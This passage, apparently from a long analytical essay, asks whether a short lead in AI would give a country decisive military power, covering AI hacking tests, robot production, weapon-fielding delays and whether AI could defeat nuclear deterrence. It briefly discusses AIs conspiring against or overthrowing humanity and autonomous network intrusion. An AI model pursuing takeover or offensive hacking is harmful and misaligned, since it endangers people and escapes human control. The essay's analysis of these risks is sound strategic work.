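The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own data. The last method is the least reliable. Simulations that match an outcome to which the model gave a very low probability are its most extreme ones, so they also tend to predict extreme outcomes afterwards. When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates got later. The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, warned of possible modelling errors, and couldn't settle on why its old model had been wrong.

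On the other hand, three of the methods assume that AI won't speed up research any further. Lifland and colleagues find that continuing the recent pace leads to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, so the forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion.

The finding also does not show that an explosion would follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. He learned most about how much research labour better AI provides, because a modest improvement in AI had produced a great deal more of it. He learned much less about whether labour can keep making up for scarce compute. He thinks that doubling the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not the more plausible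 claim that they will limit progress later.

Even this may be generous under the formula Epoch AI used to argue against a software explosion. With Epoch's σ of 0.7, ten times as much labour on fixed compute makes research 2.4 times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 implies the same algorithmic speed-up if algorithms account for half of progress. So the observed pace is compatible even with the low limit that Epoch's value implies. And if Anthropic's researchers also got more chips for their experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling wasn't a test of labour alone.

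## How long until faster AI research becomes military force?

Anthropic's researchers can use a better model on the day it finishes training, but a better torpedo has to be built and tested, and crews trained to fire it, before a navy can use it. This delay varies enormously by weapon. An AI can break into a computer network in hours, while a new American missile or aircraft typically takes more than a decade to field. The value of a short lead in AI therefore depends on which military effects arrive first and whether they are enough to win.

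### Hacking needs no factories

Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects AI to scare people with hacking before biological weapons, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and they outnumber would-be terrorists. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. The scenario predicted that by early 2026 such a model would match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take the team four hours.

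The American cyberattacks in AI 2027 have a modest military effect. They slow DeepCent by 25% and then 40%, which would stretch a six-month project to eight months and then ten. A delay of two to four months matters in a race this close, but sabotaging a research programme doesn't disarm anyone.

The best public measure of AI's hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models later broke into a much better protected network, where AISI had not planted a weak route. They succeeded in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

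AISI spent five months building this network and expected it to stay challenging for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost $1.68 million, about as much as one cruise missile.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, similar to access left behind by an earlier intruder. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, although this gave the models fewer ways in.

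The test therefore shows that AI can work its way through a hardened network that nobody is actively defending. It does not show whether AI could avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage. To cripple a military, an attacker would need to do all three on many unfamiliar networks at once, including some cut off from the internet. The damage would also have to last until the attacker's other forces could exploit it. For example, disabling an air defence system for a day would be disastrous for the defender only if bombers were already on their way.

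A harder test had similar results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on problems involving real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard problems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. If well-guarded command systems belong in that category, AI couldn't yet break into them by itself. But the success rate on hard problems more than doubled from one model to the next, and AISI considers its own result a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve it.

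### Defenders have AI too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that cybersecurity will eventually favour the defender, because developers with a superhuman bug-finder can run it on every program before release, so attackers with the same tool find nothing left to exploit. He accepts that some bugs will survive in unimportant software or where nobody has defined exactly what a program should do, but he thinks neither exception covers the systems that people's lives depend on.

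He also argues that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't write secure code, then superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

Buterin concedes that in the short term, an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder will find many bugs. A country a few months ahead would be in that position. So he and the scenario disagree less about who wins eventually than about whether the attacker's advantage lasts long enough for a war.

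Kokotajlo replied to Buterin in comments under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a rival with a trustworthy AI could quickly prepare countermeasures to any particular attack. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome, because the stronger AI could find an attack the defenders hadn't considered or sabotage their preparations. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that if the best AIs are all on the attacker's side, they can choose not to build good defences. This is a serious problem for Buterin's argument if AIs conspire against humanity, but much less of one in a conflict between the United States and China, as long as each has an AI that works for it.

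The events of autumn 2026 partly support both sides. Software makers found and fixed flaws at record rates. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That looks like the start of Buterin's endgame. But in September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could. At the time, nobody had seen attacks rise as much as patches had (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

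Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the attacks exploited a new kind of weakness, but AI was making them faster, cheaper and more persistent against organisations that had neglected basic security. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also says it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

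These attacks suggest that defenders have more trouble installing fixes than finding flaws. This is a particular problem for armed forces, which keep equipment for decades and can't update the software in a warship's radar without retesting it. Encryption is an extreme case of slow replacement. Mathematicians showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could break common codes, but the US government's standards agency didn't launch its competition for replacements until about two decades later. Pruet and colleagues add that even if a replacement had been ready immediately, organisations would have needed many more years to adopt it.

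The attacker's exclusive access may also be short-lived. In mid-2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this result doesn't predict whether such models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, a half-year American lead in hacking would be useful only if American forces were ready to exploit it in that time, and most of their weapons take far longer to change.

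### A million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence builds its own industry. American factories make roughly a million cars a month. If OpenBrain bought a tenth of those factories and they made one robot for every car they used to make, it would have 100,000 robots a month. The scenario projects that production will reach a million a month during 2028, including humanoid robots, driverless vehicles and specialised factory equipment.

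Raising output from 100,000 robots to a million takes ten times as many factories or ten times as many robots from each. The second is conceivable because a humanoid robot weighs a small fraction of what a car does. But robots need precision gears, sensors and dozens of small motors, and car factories make few of these parts. Most of the motors use rare-earth magnets, about 90% of which are made in China.

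The scenario also assumes that AI can convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. In the best-known wartime example, Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for a factory. At five times that speed, reaching the same output would take about seven months. Alexander describes the claim more loosely, as superintelligence doing in one year what 1940s officials did in three. He says he is sceptical even of that, though only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

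His case for it is that Willow Run had almost unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. A superintelligence would provide the management talent itself. Investors would provide the money, and the government would support the effort out of fear of China. As for factories, OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

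However, Willow Run was copying an existing bomber. The B-24 first flew in 1939, before Ford was involved, so the three years include no time for inventing the aircraft. OpenBrain would have to design new robots, find out what breaks, and then convert the factories. Superintelligence could design the robots very quickly and do much of the testing in simulation, but it would still have to run real gearboxes to find out whether they wear out after 2,000 hours.

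In the scenario, the robot economy doubles about once a year after the first conversions. At that pace, an initial stock of robots grows 8-fold in three years and 32-fold in five. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of growth and estimates the same pace for the second. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories could copy itself in about a year with today's physical technology. In the third, very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

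Forethought's first stage is slower than the scenario's, which reaches mass production of robots within months of superintelligence. Both estimates also assume that the supply of everything the factories need grows along with them. Mines, power stations and chip plants take years to build today, and a shortage of any one of them would limit how fast a robot economy could grow.

A country with a million robots would still have to use them to build missile factories and then missiles, so the military effect comes at least one step after the industrial one.

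### What weapons take now

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, said in June 2025 that a major weapons programme could be expected to take almost 12 years from its start to deliver even an initial capability. The Pentagon has a faster procedure that aims for something usable within five years. The 12 years include design and development, so fielding alone takes less time, but they end with the first usable units and exclude the years needed to build a large force.

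How much AI could shorten this depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If *a* is the share of the time that AI makes *m* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

new time = 12 years × [(1 − a) + a/m]

The shares in the table are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 years | 6.1 years |
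| 80% | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |

If half the time it takes to develop a weapon goes to things like flight tests and congressional budgets, doing the rest 100 times faster instead of 10 hardly helps. Even a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people would be limited by the slowest part of the process. To get a weapon into service within a year, AI has to speed up almost everything, including construction and approval.

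But much of that slowest part is a choice. Congress, auditors and test ranges slow it down because mistakes in peacetime are expensive and delay usually isn't fatal. Ukraine shows how much faster a government will move when delay is fatal. Ukrainian officials said that monthly production of small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, rose from about 20,000 at the start of 2024 to about 200,000 a year later. Manufacturers changed their designs as soon as units at the front reported that Russian jamming had defeated the old ones. Pruet and colleagues cite the same war as a case where digital operations and uncrewed systems undermined old assumptions about large weapons platforms.

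A tenfold rise in a year is a doubling about every three and a half months, much faster than the robot economy in *AI 2027*. But Ukraine didn't have to build the industries behind its drones, because it could buy motors, cameras and batteries that electronics factories, largely Chinese ones, were already making in huge numbers. Production can grow that fast as long as surplus parts are available somewhere, but an American government in a race with China couldn't count on buying them from Chinese factories.

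Small drones also have a range of only a few kilometres to a few tens of kilometres. In Ukraine they inflict heavy losses on either army when it advances, but they can't cross the Pacific or reach a missile silo deep inside China unless someone carries them there. Ukraine's quick progress with small drones is therefore good evidence for the small explosive drones that spies release near a base in *AI 2027*, but poor evidence for new fleets of ships, submarines or interceptors.

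### Learning to use it

In May 1940 France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. Germany won largely because it massed its tanks, put radios in them and trained their crews to work with aircraft. An armed force that receives AI-designed weapons would also have to work out how to fight with them.

For *AI and International Security*, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, most of them current or former officials, including a former national security adviser and the heads of RAND and the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The interviewees often said the decisive factor was whether armed forces can build AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. Richard Danzig, who thinks assimilation matters more than the technology, compared the military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another interviewee thought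 leaders already had the information they needed about AI but wouldn't believe it in their gut until they had trained and experimented with AI themselves.

The interviewees have seen from the inside how large organisations resist new technology, so their view deserves weight. But most of their experience is of peacetime institutions using tools that people had to operate. Pruet and colleagues don't report how many interviewees held each view, and they work for a company that would like governments to adopt AI faster.

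They also propose a useful measurement, compute mobilisation latency, which is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A country might own most of the world's AI chips but have them scattered among companies that are busy serving customers. A rival with fewer chips could do more in a crisis if those chips were already connected to its armed forces and intelligence agencies. In *AI 2027* the American lead in chips is enormous, yet by August 2027 nobody has linked the latest models to military command networks.

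AI could help commanders before any new weapon arrives. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later, such as moving supplies to a port that the enemy can then cut off. Suppose the harm appears at the sixth decision. A side whose AI can reliably plan seven decisions ahead could set traps that an opponent whose AI plans five ahead can't recognise. This advantage would appear suddenly, once an AI could plan far enough ahead. The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the planner has accurate information about both armies, which real headquarters seldom have.

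RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) divides the military question into quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It is a useful list because each item is a contest, and better AI can help either side of it. Mass-produced robots favour quantity, for example, but they also give an army many more machines to supply, repair and coordinate. A central AI could direct them all brilliantly until the enemy jams its communications. If each machine decides for itself instead, jamming matters less, but commanders have to trust software that they can't supervise. (The contest between hiding and finding matters most for nuclear submarines.)

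Superintelligence might shorten the learning as well. Autonomous drones need no crews to train, and an overnight update can give every machine in a fleet a new tactic. AI could fight a million simulated battles and write doctrine from the results. This would remove much of the delay that Danzig describes. It would also weaken arguments based on how slowly human soldiers learned to use electricity or radios, including Ding's argument about the slow spread of general-purpose technologies. Armies would still need to learn how the enemy really behaves, and if neither side had fought with such weapons, both would be relying on simulations that had never been checked against a real war.

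### How the lag uses up the lead

The table converts the estimates into dates, on the assumption that the leader has a working design in January 2028. The dates in the last three rows are only approximate because those rows cover processes that start earlier or involve more than one weapon.

| Military effect | Basis for the estimate | Lag | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into an undefended network | AISI's test, December 2026 | Hours | January 2028 |
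| Robots from a converted factory | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | About 7 months | August 2028 |
| The same | Alexander's version, 2025 | About 1 year | January 2029 |
| Ten times as many small drones | Ukraine, 2024 to 2025 | About 1 year | January 2029 |
| Ten times the physical output, with AI directing workers | Forethought, 2025 | A few years | About 2031 |
| A new weapon by the Pentagon's faster route | Its target | Up to 5 years | By January 2033 |
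| A major new weapon by the ordinary route | GAO, June 2025 | Almost 12 years | Late 2039 |

Pruet and colleagues don't estimate how long this will take, but they expect it to be slow. They write that much of the debate over when far more capable AI will arrive is now between two years and ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

Most of these lags are longer than the leads in the scenarios. What matters then is how quickly the rival can answer. If the rival begins its answer when it reaches the leader's level of AI, the time the leader has to use its advantage is:

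window = lead + time the rival's answer takes − the leader's fielding lag

If both sides need the same time, the window equals the lead. Suppose a leader three months ahead needs five years to field new interceptors, and the rival needs three years to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm them. The window is then 3 + 36 − 60 = −21 months, meaning the rival would have the extra missiles 21 months before the leader had the interceptors. Even with Aschenbrenner's healthy lead of two years, both sides would finish at the same time.

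The rival could do better than this, because it can start responding before its AI has caught up. A leader can keep a discovery secret inside a data centre, but its rival can see new factories and test flights by satellite. The longer the leader spends building, the more warning the rival gets. But a leader with better AI would look for weapons that are quick to field and slow to counter, and it might find some that nobody has thought of. Such weapons would make the window positive even if the lead were short.

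Fast research combined with slow production also creates a problem for the leader, which must settle on a design before production starts. If weapons research runs at ten times the human pace and the weapon takes two years to enter service, its design is 20 years out of date by then. A rival that is three months behind in research but settles on its design six months later can use everything the leader knew three months after making its own choice. The rival's weapon is then two and a half years more advanced and enters service only six months later. The leader can avoid this by improving the weapon during production, which is easy for software and hard for a ship's hull.

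An industrial explosion wouldn't turn a short lead into a large advantage either, at the pace that Forethought and *AI 2027* expect. If the two countries' robot economies start at the same size and double every year, a three-month head start gives the leader 2^0.25 times as much equipment, or 19% more. China would start with more capacity, though, since it already manufactures nearly twice as much as the United States by value. At one doubling a year, starting with twice the capacity equals a one-year head start. For a three-month lead to produce a fourfold advantage between equal economies, their robots would have to double every six weeks. Forethought expects that pace only once much smaller machines can copy themselves.

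Tom Davidson made a similar point to Kokotajlo in the comments on Buterin's essay. Kokotajlo thought that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine if the attacker needed several years to roll out physical infrastructure. They were discussing an AI trying to overthrow humanity, but the reasoning applies at least as well to China, which has its own factories, army and AI companies. Kokotajlo's view holds only if the attack doesn't require building factories first, or if it prevents the rival from using the time.

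## Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

Even a country with far better conventional weapons can't safely try to overthrow China's government while China can still destroy that country's cities. In a 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI undermines deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries will take big risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

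### The case for a disarming strike

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Situational Awareness describes three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival country and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In AI 2027, undersea drones tail submarines for the same purpose, though neither of the scenario's endings includes a disarming strike.

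The idea that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy is older than these scenarios. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that hardened silos offered less protection as missiles became more accurate, and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) builds on their work. More accurate missiles can carry much smaller warheads, which produce little fallout, so Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could make leaders less reluctant to order one. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear weapons in 2017 and concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles could destabilize deterrence.

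Pimpale mainly argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive, not physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The country leading in AI could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors it needed, while its rival struggled to pay for countermeasures.

### Why 99% may not be enough

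The attacker has to destroy almost every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at nearly the same time, before the defender launches, and intercept any missiles fired by those that survive. Suppose the defender has 100 such targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one target survives, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

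| Number of targets | All destroyed, at 95% each | At 99% each | At 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |

To have a 99% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. Firing more missiles helps but isn't enough. Two warheads that each have a 90% chance of destroying a silo have a 99% chance together, but both would miss a mobile launcher that has driven away.

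Missile defence makes it much easier to prevent retaliation. If the strike destroys 90% of 100 single-warhead missiles and interceptors stop 90% of the rest, the chance that nothing gets through is 37%, the same as if the strike destroyed 99% and there were no interceptors. If both figures are 99%, the chance rises to 99%. But a single submarine carries many missiles. If one submarine survived and launched 12 warheads, interceptors that are 90% reliable would stop all of them only 28% of the time.

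The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they might not be if one AI system located every target. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the system has located every weapon correctly and a 1% chance that the defender has fooled it completely, in which case all 100 weapons survive. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying every weapon rises from 37% to 99%. This favours the attacker, provided it knows that the chance of having been fooled is 1% rather than, say, 20%.

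### China's smaller arsenal

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025 and had been adding about 100 a year. The United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile, 1,770 of them deployed. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

In a first strike against China's nuclear forces, the number of separate targets matters more than the number of warheads. China has six missile submarines, around a hundred road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and about 350 new silos, many of them possibly empty. An attacker can't safely ignore a silo that looks empty, so any empty silos serve as decoys.

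A small arsenal also makes an imperfect strike more tempting. If an attack destroyed 99% of 600 warheads, six would remain, compared with 37 out of 3,700. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11, which would be useless against an attack with all 600 but might matter against the remaining six.

Whether six would be acceptable is a political question. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described two schools of thought. Most academics think a strike that leaves even 10% of the enemy's weapons is pointless, because the remaining weapons would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long rested on damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. China's deterrent is weaker if American leaders take the second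 view, but it gets stronger as China builds more weapons. In the table, increasing the number of targets from 100 to 300 cuts the chance of a completely successful strike from 37% to 5%.

### Finding submarines

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the sceptics' case in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, and went through it component by component on 80,000 Hours. Submarines are hard to detect because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

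AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that pick up wakes. Pimpale adds satellites with lasers, which might find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. These satellites would give only occasional sightings, so he proposes using underwater drones to follow the submarines.

A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and Pruet and colleagues point out that AI might discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. But the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. If that extended the range from one kilometre to ten, covering the world's oceans would still take more than a million detectors.

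Covering the South China Sea, where China's submarines mostly operate, would take only about 11,000 detectors, which the robot factories in *AI 2027* could build. However, China could sweep the detectors from waters near its coast, jam them, or confuse sonar by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

Following a submarine is also hard for a small drone, because the power needed to move through water rises roughly with the cube of speed. A battery that lasts 30 days at 3 knots lasts about 11 hours at 12 knots. A nuclear submarine can travel at 12 knots for months, though it makes more noise at higher speeds.

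The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines must also pass through narrow waters to reach the Pacific. But Winter-Levy says the US Navy never tracked Soviet submarines well enough for a disarming strike.

If the oceans did become transparent, China could move its missile submarines to a lake. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in western China. A lake would protect the submarines from an enemy navy, but the attacker would have a much smaller area to search.

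### Launchers, silos and tiny drones

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable to AI than submarines do. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives an AI plenty of pictures to learn from. In most public models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker narrows down a launcher's position and then bombards the whole area where it could be with nuclear weapons.

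A launcher that drives at 30 km/h could be anywhere within about 80 square kilometres ten minutes after its last sighting, and within about 700 after half an hour. Faster analysis and missiles therefore help the attacker a lot. But if the launcher drives twice as fast, the area quadruples. Lalwani also suggests netting over roads and decoy launchers, neither of which requires advanced AI.

AI could make decoys better too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist of RAND argues AI may become a "fog of war machine" that helps states deceive each other. According to Fearon, Geist also thinks that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, which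 an attacker might not face.

Silos can't move, but an attacker must hit them before their missiles launch. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Two of China's three largest silo fields are roughly that far from the sea, so American submarines would have to fire from near a hostile coast.

Aschenbrenner's tiny drones would avoid this race by being in place before the attack, but they would have to remain undetected until then. If discovering one drone is enough to alert the defender, an attacker with a million drones would have a 99% chance of surprise only if each drone's chance of discovery were below about one in a hundred million. Using fewer drones would make discovery less likely, but each would have to find and disable more of the arsenal.

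### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could instead try to stop China's leaders from ordering retaliation. American nuclear command and control uses more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such networks, and also the hardest to assess. He expects hacking to delay retaliation rather than prevent it, which would give the attacker more time to find the weapons.

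AI hacking has improved a lot since that interview, though AISI's hardened test network had no active defenders. Nuclear networks are partly cut off from outside systems, and Fearon expects states to isolate them further as the threat grows. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

Some states have prepared for losing their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the national command.

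### Intercepting what survives

Situational Awareness cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. If those had been nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through at that rate. Many of the weapons were slow drones that took hours to arrive. When Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles that October, at least two dozen got through.

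Intercontinental missiles are harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the defender has less than 30 minutes to intercept them. They can release cheap decoys, such as balloons. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an AI can't tell them apart by trajectory alone. It would have to find differences in heat, shape or small movements, which the attacker would try to disguise.

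According to Winter-Levy, the United States was considering a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Defending against a large arsenal therefore depends heavily on the cost of interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the missile's price stays the same. But he forecasts only about a tenfold cut, which would make the two cost the same.

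Pimpale's financial evidence supports an even smaller cut. Research, development and administration make up roughly 50–70% of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American rocket companies. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. He expects AI to make components cheaper as well, noting that a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 while its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold cut is therefore possible, but it depends on cheaper manufacturing and testing as well as cheaper office work.

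He also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall. That might be reasonable if the rival were many years behind in AI, but a rival only a few months behind would soon be building cheaper missiles and decoys too.

Even perfect missile defence wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reach a coastal city underwater, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. But smuggled bombs would deter the enemy only if it knew about them, and then it could start looking for them.

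### Would a president believe it?

All the parts of such an attack would have to work together the first time. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in realistic conditions. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, let alone risk American cities by acting on it.

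The attacker could test some parts of its plan by following Chinese submarines for months to see whether its drones lost them, or by tracking launchers during Chinese exercises. It couldn't test how China would behave in a crisis, when China might bring out decoys and use hiding places it had never shown before. A superintelligence with a long record of being right might still persuade a president to attack, so the inability to test the whole plan limits what leaders could know more than what they would do.

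Fearon also doubts that a country could use economic or conventional superiority to coerce a nuclear power on the issues that matter most to that power. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war can win even if it is weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have had little success in changing its behaviour. This shows that wealth and better conventional forces don't cancel out a nuclear deterrent, but not what would happen if the deterrent stopped working.

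### What a faster takeoff would change

Pruet and colleagues use the example of Columbia-class submarines, which should serve into the 2080s. Their designers had to guess what sensors the submarines would face by then. The example supposes that undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, so a level of sensing that ordinary progress would have reached in 2085 arrives in about 2035. If progress is *m* times faster, that level arrives in 2030 + 55/*m*.

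| Speed of progress in undersea sensing | Date it reaches the level expected in 2085 |
|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 2057 |
| 5 times | 2041 |
| 10 times | 2035 |
| 100 times | Mid-2030 |

The US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines will have taken about two decades to go from early design to first patrol. If sensing research ran at twice its normal pace, the Navy would have time to develop a successor. At ten times, it would have to rely on quicker countermeasures, such as decoys, new patrol areas or more weapons on land. At a hundred times, the science could change before the Navy had chosen a countermeasure. China would face the same problem. But new sensors would also take time to build and deploy, which would give the defender some extra time to respond.

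Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods if AI improves faster than states can adapt. He thinks a country could make a breakthrough in analysing data it already collects without its rival noticing, whereas new sensors across an ocean or a huge missile defence system would be obvious. Mobile launchers are therefore the part of China's deterrent most exposed to a sudden lead in AI, because better software could find them with existing satellites. A disarming strike would also have to destroy China's submarines, which probably requires new hardware.

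The sceptics' arguments about countermeasures depend heavily on takeoff speed. China could add launchers, improve its decoys and protect its command networks if it had several years, and much of this wouldn't require AI as good as America's. In a few months, it could do little more than disperse its existing forces and raise their alert level. Takeoff speed also affects the cost of interceptors, because the leading country has a large cost advantage only until its rival gets similar AI.

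Other obstacles would remain however long the lead was. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with distance, a decoy balloon in space follows the same path as a warhead, and a nuclear weapon can't destroy a bunker that is deep enough. Superintelligence might find ways around these limits, but faster research alone wouldn't remove them. A faster takeoff would also make the plan harder to test, because the leader would have less time to watch its rival's forces and find out how often its own AI is wrong.

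## Would a short lead last, and how would the rival react?

A country that wanted to disarm its rival would have to stay ahead until its weapons were ready, while the rival tried to catch up or to stop it. Takeoff speed affects both efforts.

Rivals normally catch up by hiring away staff, reading published research, stealing secrets and buying from the same suppliers, all of which take time. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs four months to hear about a new American method and get it working. At the ordinary pace of research, that puts it four months behind. If AI makes research 25 times faster, the same delay puts it more than eight years behind, measured at the ordinary pace. A fast takeoff therefore widens the gap unless copying speeds up too.

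Some kinds of copying might slow down instead. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and human spying would almost disappear if takeoff lasted only a few months. AI would do the research, so no human employee would know the important secrets, and a foreign spy couldn't get a job in a company staffed by AI. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be very good at keeping hackers out.

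A rival that steals the model's weights gets all the progress that went into them, however fast the leader made it. But a model stolen in the third month of a year-long takeoff would be out of date by the sixth month.

Shared suppliers help followers catch up because chipmakers sell each new generation to many customers at once. Export controls are meant to prevent this, but they do little in a takeoff of a few months, when both sides mostly use chips they already have. They do much more if the takeoff lasts for years.

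### The gap in late 2026

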